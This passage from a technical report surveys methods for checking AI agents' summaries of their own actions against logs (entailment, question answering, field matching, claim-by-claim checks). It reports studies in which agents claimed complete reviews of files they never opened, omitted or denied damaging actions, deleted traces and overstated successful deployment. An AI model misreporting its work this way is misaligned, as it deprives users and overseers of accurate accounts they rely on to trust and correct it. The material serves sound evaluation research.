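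Giving that event a heavy weight would expose the 49 runs whose summaries don't mention it. Whether the check catches the three denials depends on the method. An entailment check should reject them, but QuestEval's recall could count them as covered, because "no" is an answer to "Did the code run?" In ten runs, the agent also deleted or overwrote the trace the code had left. The researchers knew this because a separate monitor recorded every file change, so a coverage check needs a log that the agent can't edit.

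Results were different for database agents. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) found that agents left no usable account in at least 20% of the trials in which they caused damage, mostly because they ran out of turns before reporting. Of the reports they did write, at least 4% missed or denied the change. Both figures are lower bounds because the automatic scorer passed some misleading reports. Most of the models were small, and the two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. The results may differ because the database agents were describing commands they had issued themselves, whereas the untrusted code ran as a side effect of other work. A checker should score a missing report as zero coverage instead of skipping the session.

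### Omissions that make the rest misleading

Leaving out E1 does no harm, because no reader will draw a false conclusion from its absence. Leaving out E6 can mislead readers. "The agent sent Dana a link to the report" is true and would pass a support check, but many readers will assume that only Dana can open the link. One way to tell the two cases apart is to add the missing event to the summary and ask whether it changes how a reader would understand the other sentences.

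Fixed event weights can't determine whether an omission matters, because that depends on what else the summary contains. Suppose an agent creates a public link to a report and later removes it. A summary that mentions neither event may be acceptable, but one that mentions only the link's creation leaves the user believing that the report is still public. If a summary covers an event, it should also cover any later event that reverses it, however low the reversal's own weight.

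Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured a common case, in which an agent reviews only some of the files it was asked to review. They ran twelve models on five review tasks, 1,140 runs in all, and asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. Agents still left files unread in 774 runs, or 67.9%. A language model then sorted the reports on those runs:

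| Report on an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the gap | 152 | 19.6% |
| Doesn't mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Claims a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |

A support check may catch the 409 false claims if it can handle words like "all". It will miss the 213 reports that don't mention the unread files, because they contain no false claim about them. A coverage check that goes through the log event by event will also miss these reports, because an unread file leaves no event. Code has to compare the files the agent opened with the files the user named and add a sentence such as "The agent opened 14 of the 20 files" to the facts the coverage check looks for. If that sentence has a high weight, a report that omits the gap would fail.

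## Detecting actions credited to the wrong actor, object or version

S2 isn't an omission or an invention. Somebody did mark the report as a draft, but it was the user, not the agent. Errors of this kind start from a real event and get one detail of it wrong. On logs, the detail is usually one of four:

- The actor, as in S2.
- The object. "The agent deleted Q3.xlsx" would credit the deletion in E8 to the current file instead of the old one.
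- The source of information. "The spreadsheet gave the figure as 4800" would be wrong because the agent typed that number itself in E2.
- The version. Suppose the agent had exported the PDF before changing cell B14. "The agent sent Dana the updated report" would then be false, since the PDF would hold the old figure, even though the change, the export and the email all happened.

### Attribution errors in coding agents' reports

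Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They collected claims a coding agent made about its work and then, when a user challenged them, admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 28 (8.3%) credited work or information to the wrong thing. The object was wrong in 13, the version (which they call the artifact state) in 12, and the source in 3.

In one case, an agent pushed a fix for a release workflow to the branch of a pull request (PR) and told the user that the fix was "already on that PR". A PR is a proposal to merge one branch of the code into another. This one had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so the merged code did not include it.

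In another case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health result was real, but it was for an older commit (a saved version of the code). Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started.

In a third case, the user supplied the HTML of a card on a web page and wanted the card to show the reason for an error. The agent attributed the HTML to the wrong part of the program. It also edited a list on the Settings page but reported that the reason would appear in the card.

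Every one of these claims has a genuine event behind it, and so does S2:

| Claim | Event behind it | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent marked the report as a draft | The user typed "Draft" | Actor |
| The card will show the error reason | The agent edited the Settings list | Object |
| The HTML came from the model selector | The HTML matched a different component | Source |
| The fix is on the pull request | The agent pushed the fix after the merge | Version |
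| The new deployment is healthy | The older version passed a health check | Version |

The 8.3% is a share of admitted errors, so it doesn't measure how often agents make such mistakes. Users also had to notice the error first, and they have little reason to look when the service is healthy. None of the study's subtypes covers a wrong actor, perhaps because agents mostly report their own work and users remember what they did themselves. A separate model that summarizes a log with several actors may well confuse those actors more often.

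### S2 in an entailment check

In the invented SummaC table, S2 scores 0.60 because of E3, the event in which the user types "Draft". Part of the problem is the pronoun "It" at the start of S2. SummaC gives the entailment model one summary sentence at a time, so the model doesn't have S1, which shows that "it" means the agent.

Replacing the pronoun may not be enough for an entailment model to detect the wrong actor. "The user marked the report as a draft" and "The agent marked the report as a draft" share seven of their eight words, and entailment models have tended to rely on shared words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced HANS, a set of sentence pairs that tests for this reliance. For example, "The lawyer saw the actor" doesn't entail "The actor saw the lawyer", although the words are the same. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020)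 suggests that the reliance comes from the training data, where people paid to write entailed sentences may have saved effort by reusing the original's words.

A model can score well on an ordinary test and still miss a swapped subject and object. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared versions of BERT, an early language model, that did about equally well on a standard entailment test. Their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped.

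HANS covers only cases where the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. A summary might falsely claim, "The agent marked the report as a draft." If the premise is the single event "The user marked the report as a draft", it lacks the word "agent", and a good model may detect the error. But if the premise also includes "The agent exported Q3.pdf", it contains every word of the false claim. Using windows or groups of events as premises, which helps with fused sentences, could therefore make actor errors harder to catch.

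Extra training on such pairs can backfire. In one experiment in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, the training data included most kinds of HANS example but left out correct rewordings of passive sentences. All four models then scored zero on pairs such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", where the second sentence follows from the first.

These models are old, and current ones probably do much better. A developer can easily test this by swapping "user" and "agent" in correct log summaries and seeing whether the checker's score falls. *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) uses the same kind of rule to make false summaries of conversations.

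### Asking who acted

A question-answering check detects the error if it asks "Who marked the report as a draft?", because the summary gives "the agent" and the log gives "the user". It will probably miss the error if the question is "What did the agent mark as a draft?" A strict model would return "nothing" from the log, but a lenient one will return "the report" from both texts, so S2 passes.

Lenient answers, which ignore the false premise in a question, seem to be common in news data. Kamoi and colleagues studied questions that repeated a summary's error, where the error misused material from the article, for example by swapping names. With these questions, QAFactEval still accepted 82% of the correct phrases it tested on CNN/Daily Mail, only about 11 percentage points fewer than with error-free questions.

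QAGS can't be relied on to generate the right question either, because S2 refers to the actor only as "It". Even if QAGS selected that word as an answer, it would share no words with "the user" or "the agent", so a correct sentence would fail in the same way. It is safer to replace pronouns first and then always ask who acted in each claim.

For versions, even that rule is not enough on its own. The answer to "Is production healthy?" is "yes" in both texts. "Which commit is production running?" would expose the error, but the agent's report didn't name a commit, so a check that takes its expected answers from the summary would not include that question.

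### Swapped speakers in conversations and meetings

Nobody seems to have measured how well these checks catch log summaries that swap the user and the agent. The closest evidence comes from conversation summaries, where the equivalent error is crediting a statement to the wrong speaker.

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, illustrate the problem with an invented debate in which John supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul calls it a waste of money, and Ringo prefers pastries. They scored four summaries with BERTScore, the measure of similarity in meaning that Data-QuestEval uses to compare answers. They then used a language model to extract what the summary attributed to each speaker, and compared that with the speaker's own words.

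| Summary | Score for the whole text | Average score by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's views swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

With whole-text scoring, the swap lowers the score by only 0.07, and the false summary scores far higher than the fair paraphrase. Scoring by speaker correctly ranks the swap last, but only 0.06 below the paraphrase. This is a single toy example, but a cut-off that reliably separated the two would be hard to find.

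Results from real meetings are similar. In *What's under the hood*, Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024) had people mark errors in summaries of 35 meetings, including statements or actions credited to the wrong participant. A useful metric would score summaries with that error lower, giving a clearly negative correlation. QuestEval's correlation was positive (0.16), and those for three versions of ROUGE, which counts shared words, ranged from −0.07 to 0.07. None of these correlations was statistically significant, though a sample of 35 could easily be too small to detect a modest effect.

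Zhu, Qi and Lau (2023), in *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization*, tested ways of detecting factual errors on 1,340 sentences from summaries of chats and meetings. For errors in who did something or what they did it to, QAFactEval had an F1 of 0.45, while a method that checks entailment for small grammatical parts of each sentence had an F1 of 0.32.

They also tried two approaches that would be easy to copy for logs. The first replaces a name in the summary with other names from the conversation and flags the original if a language model assigns a higher probability to too many of the alternatives. Its F1 on these errors was 0.34 to 0.37, depending on the model. In a log with only a user and an agent, there would be just one alternative to try. The second approach trains a classifier on artificial errors, made partly by replacing names at random.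 The classifier was 98% accurate on artificial errors, but its F1 on real ones was only 0.20. Swapping "user" and "agent" may therefore be a poor way to train a checker, though it is a reasonable way to expose a weak one.

The closest match to an agent's log is 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether a summary had confused the speakers, for example by reporting that the assistant called a recipe "yummy" when the human had. They also asked whether a summary had linked the wrong items, an error that resembles naming the wrong object of an action in a log summary.

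| Model | Balanced accuracy, wrong speaker | Balanced accuracy, wrong link |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 58.7% | 57.5% |

These models are now at least a year old, and current ones would probably score higher. But they often missed a swap even though every turn in the transcripts was labeled "Human" or "Assistant". Errors may also be harder to detect in conversations than in other text. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual test, every model was about 6 to 10 percentage points less accurate at detecting wrong names and other entities in dialogue summaries than in answers to questions.

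### Comparing fields before wording

Unlike a conversation, a log usually stores the actor and the object in separate fields, which ordinary code can compare exactly. *OSynth* (2026), a benchmark of artificial meetings, similarly uses its full record of each meeting to score separately whether a system names the right speaker and whether it assigns each task to the right person.

*Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) presents SRLScore, an earlier method that tries to recover such fields from prose. It splits each sentence into up to seven fields: who acted, whether the sentence is negated, the verb, what was acted on, the recipient, the time and the place. For each fact in the summary, it finds the best-matching fact in the source and averages the similarity of the fields. On the summaries collected for QAGS, with settings chosen for each dataset, its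 correlation with human scores was 0.67 for CNN/Daily Mail and 0.20 for XSum, both higher than those of QAGS.

Averaging the field scores can hide a wrong actor, object or version. An article reported the retirement of the cricketer Chris Tremlett, and the summary called him James. SRLScore gave the summary 0.87, while the human score was 0. Averaging three fields would explain the 0.87. Three of the five words in "Former England seamer James Tremlett" match the article, which gives 0.6, and the other two fields match perfectly, so the average is 2.6/3. In a log summary, one wrong field should be enough to reject a claim.

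A safer procedure would use the fields to decide which events can support a claim at all:

1. Replace pronouns and names in the summary with identifiers. "It" becomes the agent's identifier, and "the report" becomes the identifier of Q3.xlsx or Q3.pdf.
2. Have a language model extract the actor, object and version from each claim, along with the source if the claim gives one.
3. Use code to keep only the events whose fields match.
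4. Run the entailment or question-answering check against those events alone.
5. If the claim fails, drop one field at a time and run the check again. If it now passes, that field is probably the error.

For S2, the filter removes E3 because its actor is the user. The highest remaining score in S2's column of the invented table is 0.03, so the claim fails. Without the actor filter, E3 is included and the highest score rises to 0.60. The checker can then report to the user that they, not the agent, typed "Draft".

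The filter deliberately leaves out the verb. SRLScore gave only 0.10 to a correct summary that used "resign" where the article had "step down", and log summaries reword actions just as freely. A language model is better suited to judging whether two verbs describe the same action.

Checking versions takes more than testing for identical identifiers. If an agent created a fix after a pull request merged, the merge can't include that fix, so code can reject a claim that the fix was merged in that pull request by comparing the two times. To check a claim that the fix was deployed, the code should test whether the running commit contains the fix, because a later commit might contain it too.

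"Deployed and healthy" also doesn't specify a version. SRLScore ignores fields that the summary leaves empty, which makes sense for news, where leaving out a date isn't an error. Here, ignoring the missing version would let the false claim pass. A sensible default is to assume that the claim refers to the version the agent has just produced.

### Shared accounts, subagents and renamed files

Nobody appears to have tested this procedure on action logs, but some of its weak points are predictable. Extracting the fields is probably not the worst of them. Cunningham and colleagues had three experts review what a language model had extracted about 30 speakers from debate summaries, and found the extractions 96% accurate. Finding the right identifier is harder. With the web page card, the agent was wrong about which part of the code produced it. A checker that made the same mistake would match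 the claim to the edited Settings list and pass it.

If an agent works through the user's own account, the log may record both under one name, and comparing fields can't tell their actions apart. The agent's own record of tool calls can help, since an event whose timestamp matches a tool call to the second is probably the agent's. Giving the agent a separate account is more reliable, but that account has to stay the same over time. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) makes this point about meeting transcripts, where facts from different meetings can't be linked reliably unless each person keeps one identity across meetings. Likewise, an agent's actions can't be linked reliably across sessions if the log gives it a new identifier in each one.

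When a main agent delegates work, it can be unclear which agent a summary should credit. If a subagent runs the tests and the main agent reports "I ran the tests", most users wouldn't mind, but someone investigating a security breach might. The log should record both who acted and on whose behalf, so that a checker can apply whichever standard suits the reader. Yang and colleagues note that subagents also return summaries to the agent that called them. If the main log holds only such a summary, the claim "the tests passed" rests only on the subagent's report, and the checker should fetch the subagent's own log before accepting it.

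A checker that identifies files by name can make mistakes when files are renamed. If the agent renames Q3.xlsx to Q3_final.xlsx, the checker will treat one file as two and reject true claims. If the agent then creates a new Q3.xlsx, the checker will treat two files as one and may accept false claims. Code can follow a file through every rename in the log, but not through one the user made in a program the log doesn't cover. Comparing hashes of the file's contents would link the old and new names, provided nobody edited the file in between and no other file is an exact copy.

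## Checking claims about purpose, cause and success

Comparing actors, objects and versions finds nothing wrong with S4, "It deleted an outdated file to free up space." The agent did delete Q3_old.xlsx. The log just doesn't give a reason. S4 contains three claims, and E8, the deletion, settles only one of them:

| Claim in S4 | Evidence in the log | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted a file | E8 | Entailed |
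| The file was outdated | Only its name, Q3_old.xlsx | Neutral |
| The agent wanted to free up space | None | Neutral |

E8 doesn't support the last claim, because it records only the deletion, and S4 presents freeing space as the purpose. Deleting a file often frees space, whatever the reason for deleting it. The agent could also have deleted the file to stop anyone sending Dana the wrong version, or by mistake, and the log entry would look the same.

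The log doesn't contradict the purpose either. The lack of a matching event was enough to rule out S2, but even a complete log of actions may contain no reasons. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes the same gap in agents' traces, which can record every edit without showing why a shared file was part of the task, or record a sent message without showing which request authorized the recipient.

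Suppose the agent had written, just before E8, that it was removing the old copy so nobody would open it by accident. Most readers would then say the log contradicts S4, although strictly the label would still be neutral, because the agent could have had two reasons. Treating a different stated reason as a contradiction seems sensible, since a summary that gives one reason implies that it was the main one.

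### Contradicted or not recorded

An entailment model might give these probabilities, which are invented, to three claims about the Q3 log:

| Claim | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted Q3_old.xlsx | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The agent wanted to free up space | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Only Dana can open the link | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

A checker that keeps only the entailment score gives the last two claims the same score, 0.05, but the user needs to respond to them differently. The claim about the link is false, so the user should probably restrict access at once. The claim about free space may well be true, so the user can ask the agent about it or ignore it.

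If the checker labels both claims "unsupported", a user who investigates a few harmless claims about purpose may stop reading the warnings and miss the one about the link. If it labels both "false", it reports an error that may not exist.

SummaC gained almost nothing from the neutral and contradiction scores, but its benchmark tested only whether a checker could identify consistent summaries, not whether it could tell unsupported claims from contradicted ones. The neutral and contradiction labels also need testing before anyone relies on them. In Dušek and Kasner's restaurant example, the model assigned most of the probability to contradiction when the text had only left out a fact.

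Yang and colleagues made a similar distinction when they labeled coding agents' claims by hand. They separated claims that the records contradict from claims that go beyond the records, and noted that an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Of the 395 claims they collected, 56 remained unresolved because the records didn't establish the relevant facts.

### Purposes and judgments inside single words

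"To free up space" is easy to recognize as a statement of purpose. The word "corrected" in S1 is easier to miss, but it also goes beyond the log, which shows only that a figure changed. "Outdated" in S4 does the same by implying that a newer version had replaced the file. The name Q3_old.xlsx hints at this, but people also put "old" in the names of files they want to keep.

Words such as "fixed", "restored", "cleaned up", "duplicate" and "unnecessary" also express judgments that the log may not support. A checker can test for this by replacing each word with a more neutral one and checking the sentence again. If "The agent changed a figure" passes and "The agent corrected a figure" fails, the judgment in "corrected" is unsupported. The checker can then suggest the neutral sentence, which keeps the supported part of the claim.

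Sometimes the log justifies the stronger word. "Corrected" would have some support if the agent had opened an invoice showing 4800 before it edited the cell. It would have more support if the user had asked the agent to change 4200 to 4800 because the first number was a typo.

### Ranking the evidence for a purpose

The table ranks four kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest, with invented examples of what the log might contain about the deletion in E8.

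| Evidence | Example | What a summary could fairly say |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | The user asked the agent to delete old files because the disk was full | It deleted the file to free up space, as you asked |
| The agent's statement at the time | Before deleting the file, the agent wrote that the disk was nearly full | It deleted the file and gave disk space as its reason |
| The pattern of actions | The agent checked the disk, found it 98% full and then deleted the file | It found the disk nearly full, then deleted the file |
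| General plausibility | People often delete old files to save space | It deleted the file |

The user's instruction ranks first because the agent didn't write it and it came before the action. It explains only the actions it covers, so "Send Dana the Q3 report" explains why the agent emailed Dana but not why it deleted a file.

An agent's own statement is weaker evidence. A reason that first appears in the final report can't support that report, and even a reason given beforehand may not have driven the action. In one test in *Project Ariadne* (2026), researchers forced an agent to accept a premise denying human-caused climate change. Its final answer was almost identical to its original one, with a similarity of 0.97, so its written reasoning apparently had little effect on the answer. Although the agent was answering questions rather than operating a computer, the result supports writing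 "gave disk space as its reason" instead of "to free up space".

Many logs don't state the agent's reason for acting. Of the 5,851 coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 670 included any of the agent's recorded thinking, and half of those entries were 40 characters or shorter. Agents also stated plans in their ordinary messages, but only 27% of the roughly 30,000 passages the researchers searched contained one. In a hand-checked sample of 171 plans extracted by a language model, 33 weren't in the text. Some of these errors came from the model mistaking a description of a fix for a plan to carry it out. A checker should therefore require an exact quotation of the stated reason, which ordinary code can look up in the log.

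Developers could make agents record a reason for every step. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes such records and software that compares them with independently captured tool calls. If an agent investigating a network fault says it wants to rule out a problem with DNS, the system that translates domain names into IP addresses, the captured calls should include a DNS check. If the check is missing, something is wrong with the stated purpose. Finding the check shows only that the action fits that purpose, since the agent might have had another.

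A pattern of actions can be convincing evidence of purpose. In the Q3 log, the email failed because the attachment was too large, and the agent then created a link to the same file and emailed that. The link is hard to explain except as a way around the size limit. The pattern doesn't explain why the agent let anyone open it, since a link for Dana alone would have worked too. A claim about purpose is neutral if some other likely purpose would have left the same log.

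### Inferring goals from recorded actions

A strict checker would reject every purpose that nobody stated, including the good inference about the link, while a lenient one would accept a likely guess. Leniency has some merit, because a summary without purposes can read like a list of clicks, and a checker that flags every inference will often flag true ones. The argument for strictness is that readers can't tell a good guess from a recorded fact.

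Yang and colleagues give an example in which leniency seems right. A coding agent reported that `npm install`, a command that installs JavaScript packages, had generated package-lock.json. The log showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the command succeeded, but the agent never looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, while the study's automatic detector rejected it because the agent hadn't checked. However, people's purposes are much less predictable than the effects of a familiar command.

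*Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people and models can guess a user's goal. It used existing recordings of people carrying out set tasks on websites and Android phones. People and models saw the screens and actions without the task description and wrote down what they thought the goal was. The researchers had the original description, so they could compare each guess with the actual goal.

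One way to compare two goals is to check whether completing one would always complete the other. The goals match fully if this holds in both directions and partially if it holds in only one. For example, buying the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh also completes the goal of buying a ticket to Edinburgh, but a ticket to Edinburgh might not be the earliest one, so these goals match partially.

| Who inferred the goal | Web: full match | Web: partial | Android: full match | Android: partial |
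|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 13% | 76% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 22% | 57% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 42% | 59% | 19% |

Both models date from 2024, and current ones should do better. But some of the human errors came from recordings that didn't show the user's goal, and a better model couldn't recover it either. In one recording, the user had to book a truck with 12-inch wheels. The only such truck was also the cheapest, and both people inferred that the user wanted the cheapest truck. In another, the task was to turn on Wi-Fi, which was already on, so the recording only showed someone looking at the settings.

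On Android, the two people's guesses matched each other 94% of the time but matched the actual goal only 76% of the time. They often guessed the same goal, usually one more general than the real task. Asking several judges whether a purpose sounds right therefore can't replace evidence for it.

Anyone inferring purposes from ordinary logs would probably do worse than these figures. Berkovitch and colleagues removed recordings in which the actions didn't achieve the goal, about 5% of the web examples and 17% of the Android ones, but real sessions include failures and abandoned tasks. They also tested whether the goal of a whole session could be inferred. An agent's log usually includes the user's request, so the overall goal is often known, and the hard part is inferring the purpose of single steps such as E8. There seems to be no comparable test for single steps.

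Later work by Cohen and colleagues shows how easily models add purposes. When they asked a small model to summarize each step along with the user's intent, it speculated too much, so they gave it a separate field for speculation and discarded that field before combining the summaries. The target descriptions in the training data also included details missing from the step summaries, which trained the model to add unsupported details, so they removed the missing details from the targets. With this approach, an 8-billion-parameter model did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro on web tasks and about as well on Android. They suggest that human agreement of 80% and 76% may be a practical ceiling, since a user could choose the same flight for its price or its departure time.

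A log summarizer could keep the speculation field and show it separately, marked as a guess. The main summary could include an inferred purpose only when the pattern of actions leaves no other likely explanation. For example, it could include "It sent a link because the attachment was too large" but not "to free up space." This would not fully satisfy either side, but users would know which statements the log supports.

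### Causes that nobody isolated

Claims about causes can also go beyond the record. A summary can safely say "The email failed because the attachment was too large" if the log shows that the mail system returned that error. If the log shows only that the email failed, the stated cause is a guess.

Yang and colleagues classified 339 mistaken or unsupported claims. Of these, 25 (7.4%) gave a cause that the evidence didn't establish, and another 17 stated an incorrect technical rule. None of the study's categories covers an agent's reasons for acting. This isn't evidence that agents report their reasons accurately, because the study started from claims that users had challenged, and users seldom have any basis for challenging a reason.

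In one case, an app played no sound. Another agent, asked to assess the problem, suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. The final report stated as fact that this component produced a stream without audio data. An entailment check could catch the change, because "might not" doesn't entail "doesn't", but only if the evidence identifies the first statement as a hypothesis. If a template rewrote the hypothesis as "The assessment found that the component receives no audio", the false certainty would already be in the evidence.

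A successful fix isn't enough to identify the cause either. The agent later bypassed a larger part of the audio system and the sound worked, but the fault could have been anywhere in that part. To support the specific claim, the log would need to include a test that changed only the suspected component. Without one, it is still fair to write that the sound returned after the change.

### Success that the log doesn't establish

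Overstated success was much more common, accounting for 235 of the 339 claims (69.3%). Yang and colleagues divide it into three groups, which add up to 237 because two claims belong to more than one:

| What the agent overstated | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the work was complete | 110 | It said all changes were in place, but had updated only some of the controls on a page |
| Which conditions the work handled | 71 | It raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000, but the interface still requested 100 results |
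| What an intermediate result proved | 56 | It said a plugin should start normally after a limited test |

The agent rebuilt the plugin, an add-on for the coding tool OpenCode, and tested its startup with a mock client, a simple stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin "should start normally" and would not hang. The plugin hung when the user tried it immediately afterward.

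The log at that point supported the claim that the test had passed. It neither supported nor contradicted the claim that the plugin would start in OpenCode, because the test hadn't used OpenCode's real services. The log contradicted that second claim only after the user tried to start the plugin. A checker that runs before the report goes out should therefore flag the claim as untested, not false. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting that the test passed with the mock client and that startup in OpenCode still needs to be checked.

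The word "should" doesn't fix the original sentence, because the user still received an assurance that the test couldn't justify. However, the annotators did not label a claim unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test. Penalizing every confident statement would also encourage agents to withdraw claims that the log supports. Yang and colleagues propose testing evaluators with an overstated, an accurate and an overly cautious report on the same work. A good evaluator would score the accurate report highest.

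### Claims to have reviewed everything

Most claims of success require someone to interpret the result, but a claim to have read every file can be checked almost mechanically. Smyth and colleagues built their study of overclaiming around this kind of claim. They define overclaiming as when an agent's final response reports work, or a level of completion, that evidence in its own context contradicts. Applying this definition doesn't require judging whether the agent meant to deceive or whether its conclusions were right.

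The five tasks were a security audit, an infrastructure review, a release check, a review of mathematical proofs and a planning exercise, with between 100 and 519 files to read. All the files for a task fitted within each commercial model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, and the researchers didn't break any tools or hide any inputs. Agents still left files unread in most runs, and how they reported the gap varied widely by model:

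| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a complete review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 56% | 40% | 4% |

Grok-4.6 looks by far the most reliable of these four when only contradicted claims count. When reports that omit the gap also count as misleading, Claude Opus 5 has the lowest rate, though it is still high at 59%.

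Some claims were plainly false. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Other claims were literally true but used a verb that suggested more than the model had done. GPT-5.6-terra, another OpenAI model, correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had opened only 136 of them. An entailment model that treats "compiled" as roughly the same as "reviewed" would wrongly conclude, as a hurried reader might, that GPT-5.6-terra had reviewed all 221.

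The researchers had planted defects in the files to measure how the gaps affected detection. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file. Runs that reported a gap missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete.

A model can also open a file without checking its contents. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model a single defective proof. Some of its reports restated the faulty step in corrected form and then certified the proof. They also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The log would support the claim that the model "read" the file, but not that it "verified" the proof. Words like "verified" need their own evidence, such as a test result or a calculation.

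In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required six of the models to delegate part of the reading to subagents or prohibited them from doing so. Requiring delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%. All these rates come from demanding tasks that the researchers designed partly to bring out the problem, so they shouldn't be read as rates for everyday work.

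### Completion claims by agents that build agents

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to create new agents from written requirements, add features to existing ones, or improve an agent's score on a benchmark. They compared the final reports on new and improved agents with what the coding agents had done, the files they had delivered and the test feedback they had received.

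| | New agents | Improved agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final reports | 42 | 19 |
| Reports claiming completion | 23 | 17 |
| Of these, contradicted by the records | 6 | 3 |
| Reports admitting partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |
| Of these, contradicted by the records | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion were contradicted in this way. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In another, an agent built on Qwen3.6, a small open model, described its work as "complete" and "validated" just one round after both practice cases had scored 5 out of 100.

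The audit counted only contradictions. A failure on the hidden tests didn't count against a report, because the coding agent had never seen those tests. This is fair to the agent, but it means a report could pass the audit even if the product barely worked, and the new agents averaged only 11 out of 100 on the hidden tests. The counting rule may also help explain why the audit faulted 15% of all reports, while Yang and colleagues, whose definition includes claims that go beyond the records, found an unfaithful claim in 37%. The tasks were too different to tell how much of the gap comes from the definition.

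One study examined existing agents after coding agents had added features to them, and checked what the modified agents reported about their own work. In 13 of 33 cases, the modified agent reported an outcome that its logs or files contradicted. One said it had applied a change exactly once, but the records showed that it had never applied the change locally and that a file was still missing. Its effects log still contained a "completed" entry. A checker that accepted this entry as proof would have passed the false claim, so checkers need to give more weight to what the environment returned than to what the agent wrote.

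None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was contradicted. But even if one in ten such reports were wrong, a sample of 21 would contain no errors about 11% of the time. Still, a checker that can't examine every claim closely should probably start with unqualified claims of completion.

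## Checking each claim with a large language model

SummaC and QAGS rely on small models that read a sentence or a short passage at a time. A newer method keeps their logic, comparing each piece of a summary with the evidence for it, but gives the work to a large language model that can read many events together. It has five steps:

1. Split the summary into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
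3. Find the events that bear on the claim.
4. Label the claim as supported, contradicted or not recorded.
5. Cite the events behind the label.

### Origins in FActScore

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) applied an early version of this method to biographies written by language models. They checked atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, rather than whole sentences, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A language model splits the biography into facts, and a search retrieves passages from Wikipedia. Another model then reads the passages and one fact, and answers "True" or "False". The score is the fraction of facts that are supported. They also tried the question-answering approach, but it did worse because they had too little control over the questions.

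The best automatic scores came within two percentage points of the human scores, but an accurate overall score can hide wrong judgments about individual facts. When ChatGPT judged biographies it had written, it scored them 65.1%, compared with 58.3% from people, because it accepted too many unsupported facts. A smaller model combined with a second test scored them 58.7%. It was worse at judging individual facts, but the unsupported facts it accepted and the supported facts it rejected roughly cancelled out. This method is adequate for ranking language models, but of little use to someone who wants to know whether one email was sent as described.

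The score also relies on the assumptions that nobody could dispute whether a fact has support, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Wikipedia biographies come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but logs don't, because the same test can fail and later pass, and creating a public link matters more than opening a spreadsheet. For a log, it is better to keep the label for each claim and drop the percentage.

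### S3 step by step

S3 reads, "It emailed Dana the report as a PDF attachment." A sensible split gives two claims, one that Dana got the report by email and one that the report was a PDF attachment. Rewriting replaces "It" with "The agent" and "the report" with "the Q3 report".

The checker then retrieves every event that mentions Dana or Q3.pdf, in this case E4 to E7. If it retrieved only the closest match, it might return E7 and miss the failed attachment in E5.

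| Claim | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emailed Dana the Q3 report | Supported | E6 created a link to the PDF, and E7 emailed it |
| The agent sent Dana the Q3 report as a PDF attachment | Contradicted | E5 failed because the attachment was too large, and E7 sent a link |

The first label is slightly generous, since a strict reader might not count a link as the report. The second label depends on the log being complete, because an unlogged third email could have included the PDF.

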